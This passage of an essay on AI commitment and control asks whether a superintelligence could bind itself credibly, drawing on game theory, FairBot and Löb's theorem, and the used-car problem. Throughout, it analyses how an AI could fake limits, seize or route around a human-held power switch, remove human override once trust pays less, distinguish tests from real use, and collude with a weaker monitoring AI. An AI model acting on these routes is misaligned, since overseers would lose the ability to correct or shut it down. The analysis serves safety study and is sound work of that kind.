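People might also be unhappy simply because they lived at the mercy of something they couldn't resist. An AI that cared about them would have a reason to relieve that fear, even if it didn't need their work or information. But it might find it easier to persuade them that it had limits than to accept real ones, and the deception would be enough unless it also cared whether their beliefs were true.

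The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that people could and should try to design superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI might want limits, as Ulysses did, to protect against its own later mistakes. Those limits could also stop it from helping in an emergency. Suppose a limit prevents 100 units of harm when the AI's judgement is wrong and 10 units of good when it is right. The AI should accept the limit if it expects to be wrong more than about 9% of the time. If it expects to be wrong less often, it has a reason to accept the limit only if the trust it gains from people makes up the difference.

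## Whether a single superintelligence could bind itself and prove it

A superintelligence might want a limit it couldn't break, perhaps because people would open more mines if it had one, or because it distrusted its own judgement. It would then need a way to create the limit and a way to show people it was real.

Kings could find someone else to hold them to their word, such as a parliament or a foreign power. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

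A democratic world republic could be a singleton and still have courts that restrain its president, because a singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals. A unitary superintelligence is a harder case, since one set of goals directs everything it does. If humans gained the power to punish it, it would no longer be supreme. It could choose to share power with them, as William III did with Parliament, but it would have to do so in a way it couldn't reverse.

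### Sub-agents with a veto

The AI could create several sub-agents and give each a veto over changes to its rules. In the English example, three bodies, each with a 20% chance of favouring default, reduced the risk to 0.8% if they decided independently. But three copies of the same AI, with the same goals and information, would all favour default at the same time, so the risk would stay at 20%.

Copies of a superintelligence that share one set of goals have no separate interests to defend. Members of Parliament, by contrast, had their own money to protect from William, and the captains in Myerson's strong court had their own pay to protect.

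Copies could still protect the AI against mistakes. If it feared that a clever argument might mislead it, it could keep one copy from hearing the argument and let that copy refuse, much as Ulysses relied on men with wax in their ears. But if breaking a promise really would serve the AI's goals, a well-informed copy would agree to break it.

A veto would restrain the AI itself only if the sub-agents had different goals and enough power to stop the AI from deleting or rewriting them. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that an AI would create such agents. He imagines a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak, and an AI that wants only to make paperclips and starts with no power to seize anything. Gans assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires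 a specialist in gaining power.

In Gans's model, the paperclip AI has the same trouble controlling its creations that humans have controlling it. The specialist would become stronger than the AI that made it and would use every resource it could get to become stronger still, so the paperclip AI would lose even the metal it had obtained by trade. Because it foresees this, it never switches the specialist on and stays too weak to rob anyone.

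The paperclip AI might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of collecting metal and handing it over. Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain that it had collected enough metal or that it would not be needed again, so it would keep gathering power and avoid switching itself off.

Gans's result depends heavily on his assumption that the paperclip AI's loss is certain. Suppose the AI has 10 tonnes of metal and a loyal specialist could bring it 1,000. To maximize the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. Thompson rejects the restriction for his own models, in which the superintelligence is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

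Neither view helps an AI that wants sub-agents able to veto its decisions. If Gans is right, it won't create sub-agents strong enough to resist it. If Thompson is right, it can create sub-agents safely, but only because it can overrule them whenever it likes.

Gans's jungle ranks agents on a single scale of power, so anyone who can resist an agent can also rob it. Hobbes made a similar assumption when he argued that a judge over the sovereign would be a new sovereign. But a sub-agent might control just one thing, such as the only key to a weapons store. It could then refuse to unlock the store without having enough power to rule the AI. This would bind the AI only if the AI couldn't break the lock or build more weapons elsewhere.

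### Giving humans something it needs

The AI could give humans control of its electricity and tell them to cut the supply if it broke its word. This resembles Patell and Guest's idea of pledging assets that would be forfeited if the promise were broken. Thompson mentions bonds posted for good behaviour, but only for cases where humans are still strong enough to punish the AI.

Suppose the AI would gain 100 by breaking its promise and lose 300 if humans cut the power. It keeps the promise as long as it depends on their electricity. But if it can build its own power stations for 50, it can build them, then break the promise and gain 50 overall. To prevent this, humans would have to notice the construction and cut the power before the stations were finished. A promise not to build power stations would need its own penalty.

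The AI might also seize the switch. Schelling's house buyer could make his bet harder to cancel by betting with many people, and the AI could similarly make its shutdown harder to block by giving thousands of people the ability to cut its power. But any of them might cut it by mistake, or threaten to cut it unless the AI did them a favour.

Humans could control a decision instead of a resource, as central bankers do. This would restrain the AI only if whatever carried out the decision obeyed the humans. If the AI ran all the machines, it could ignore their decision.

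Even an AI that accepted human control at first would have a reason to end it later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a drawback for an AI whatever its goal, so an AI could want to end it without disliking humans. Suppose the AI loses 5 units of value a year from the risk of being overridden but gains 40 from the trust people give it for accepting that risk. It is then better off letting people keep the power to override it. If machines take over most human work and trust is then worth only 3 units, the AI would be better off removing that power, and by then people would have little else to bargain with.

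### Rewriting its own goals

An AI might be able to change what it wants, which no king could do. If the ruler who borrowed 100 could make himself dislike defaulting as much as he disliked losing 110, he would repay, and a lender who knew this would lend to him. He would need nobody else to hold him to it, so he seems to escape Hobbes's objection that someone bound only to himself is not bound.

The AI might change its goals back. As with McCallum's central bank contracts, the temptation would remain, but now it would be to rewrite the code rather than to break the promise.

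Whether the AI would give in depends on what its new goal is. If it wants a high score, and its code subtracts 110 points whenever it breaks a promise, it can delete that line of code and then break the promise without losing points. If it instead wants the promise to be kept, it can foresee that deleting this goal would lead it to break the promise, so it leaves the goal alone. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if their lives would be easier afterwards.

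Many AI researchers expect an AI with almost any goal to protect that goal in this way, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has dropped. This would help preserve a promise once the AI had adopted it as a goal. But it also gives the AI a reason to refuse the new goal in the first place, since an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer of them if it took on another goal.

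It might accept the change if that would bring it more paperclips. In the example of the new mines, an impatient AI earned more under a cap it couldn't break, so by its old goal it would do better to become an AI that keeps its caps. It would still want the new goal to be as narrow as people would accept, and it would be much better than they are at finding gaps in the wording.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the general expectation that a rational agent will preserve its goals. It argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it. If so, a rational AI could more easily adopt a promise as a goal, but could also more easily drop it. However, an AI that chose each action by its expected effect on its present goals would keep those goals anyway. How developers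 build the AI may therefore matter more than what rationality requires.

The promise would also have to survive as the AI improved itself. Gans suggests that an AI becomes a different entity when it learns and reprograms itself, and he leaves open whether the old AI can commit the new one to its original goals. His argument for self-restraint works only if the old AI can't do this, because otherwise it could gain power without creating a rival. But an AI would need this ability to make its promises last, so an AI that could bind itself would also have solved the problem that, on Gans's account, keeps it from seeking power.

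Patell and Guest raised the same worry about successor systems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which studies how to design goals that accept updates from people, defines a goal as *recursively corrigible* if it accepts updates and any agents it gives an AI reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. A lasting promise would need a similar rule for successors. But accepting updates also makes a promise easier to cancel, because whoever controls the updates can remove a promise made to someone else.

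### Programs that can read each other

Even if an AI bound itself, people would still have to be able to tell. Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which two computer programs read each other's source code before they act.

They usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police invite each of two prisoners to inform on the other. Both serve two years if they stay silent and three if they both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Whatever the other does, each prisoner saves himself a year by informing, so both inform and serve three years, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

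Now suppose each prisoner sends a program to decide for him, and each program can read the other. The two programs are in a *program equilibrium* if neither prisoner could do better by sending a different one. Both programs staying silent can then be an equilibrium. A program called CliqueBot stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise informs. If both prisoners send CliqueBot, each serves two years. If one of them sends anything else, the other's CliqueBot informs on him and he serves at least three. But CliqueBot would also inform on a program that differed from it by a single space.

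Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, meaning stay silent, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can betray FairBot while FairBot stays silent, as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

It's less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains how a result in logic called Löb's theorem settles this. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of *P* existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. According to Löb's theorem, a system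 that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. So a proof of *P* exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Two FairBots can recognise each other even if their programmers used different languages. They don't need unlimited time either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that they still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is large enough.

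This solves the lender's problem without a court or any future business, because each side can check what the other will do before acting. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could make deals this way. A human dealing with an AI would have to do what FairBot does, which is to read the AI and work out what it would do. Barasz and colleagues say their result has no direct implications for people, who can't read one another nearly as well.

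They also designed a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but betrays any program that would cooperate no matter what. They defend this by pointing out that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for not making them sicker. People who would trust an AI whatever it was like would give it the same opportunity to betray them.

The best language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about short programs in games like these. But those programs are readable code, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training.

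Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, ask what happens when each player can see only part of the other's program. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game (leaving aside programs chosen at random), so the prisoners inform on each other again.

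In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an AI gains if it can replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. People who foresee this won't cooperate, even if they can't make such a swap themselves. Testing doesn't remove the problem because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program that has passed a set of tests can still behave differently on anything outside them. Tests deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

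### The used-car problem

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's promise to a used-car salesman's. The salesman wants $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. He says it works. She should buy it only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance he is telling the truth, and his word doesn't help her decide because a dishonest salesman would say the same.

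A clever salesman can work out who understands cars, then show working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might likewise keep its promises to those who could detect a false one, and break its promises to humans. Even if an AI had bound itself, people couldn't tell it apart from one that was lying or had misjudged what it would do later.

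The AI could offer people a tool for reading its mind, but they would have no better reason to trust the tool than to trust the AI. Suppose they think there's a 30% chance that the AI's commitment is real. An AI with a real commitment would give them a working tool that confirms it, but a dishonest AI would give them a fake tool that shows the same result. Their estimate should therefore stay at 30%.

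A test that people designed themselves could help. If every AI with a real commitment passed it, and only a tenth of the others did, a pass would raise the estimated chance that the commitment is real from 30% to about 81%, just enough for the car buyer. If half of the others passed, it would rise to only 46%.

The car buyer loses nothing by walking away, but people who refuse a superintelligence's offer might. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI company whose reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the company's own AI. A 30% chance that the company's AI would keep its word might then be worth taking. But the AI has a practical reason to bind itself only if the company would have refused a false promise.

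### Ways to check

Checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs about FairBot-like programs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. People can trust a proof that Lean accepts even if they don't trust whoever wrote it, so they could also use proofs written by a superintelligence. (It might find a flaw in the checker, so they would want several independent ones.)

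They would still need a theorem worth proving, and Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows one that can be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and that also means the AI will be good for everyone. A promise can be much narrower. People might ask for a proof that the lock on a power station opens only when five of nine keyholders agree. They would also have to know that the lock was running the program they had checked, on chips that worked as designed. Even then, the proof wouldn't stop the AI from building another power station.

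A weaker AI that people had better reason to trust could help them examine a superintelligence. It could read far more code than they could, and it might not need to be as capable as the system it checks. But a superintelligence that could fool people might fool the weaker AI too, or persuade it to collude. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent AIs colluding against the people who oversee them, and in their experiments greater transparency led to more cooperation. Letting the weaker AI see inside the stronger one could therefore help it check a promise, but could also help the two make a secret deal. AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute.

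People would have the best chance of checking a promise while the AI was still weak. They would control its chips and could test copies of it or shut it down. They could also try to train it to value the promise, rather than wait for it to change its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the effects of such training would last, and say that an AI clever enough to design a strong safeguard could also leave itself a way round it. People could design the safeguard themselves, but it might be easier to defeat.

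They could also increase the AI's abilities in small steps and check after each one that the promise still held. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could do something similar by building a third that both trusted and giving it power a little at a time. The two could supervise the work because they would understand what they were building. People would have to notice when the AI had learned to fool their tests, but a successful deception would look the same as passing.

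An AI's promise not to become supreme might be easier to check than a promise to behave well once it is. People could look for new data centres, factories and power stations without knowing the AI's intentions, and if they found any, they could still shut the AI down. They would be more likely to miss it if the AI became more capable through better software.
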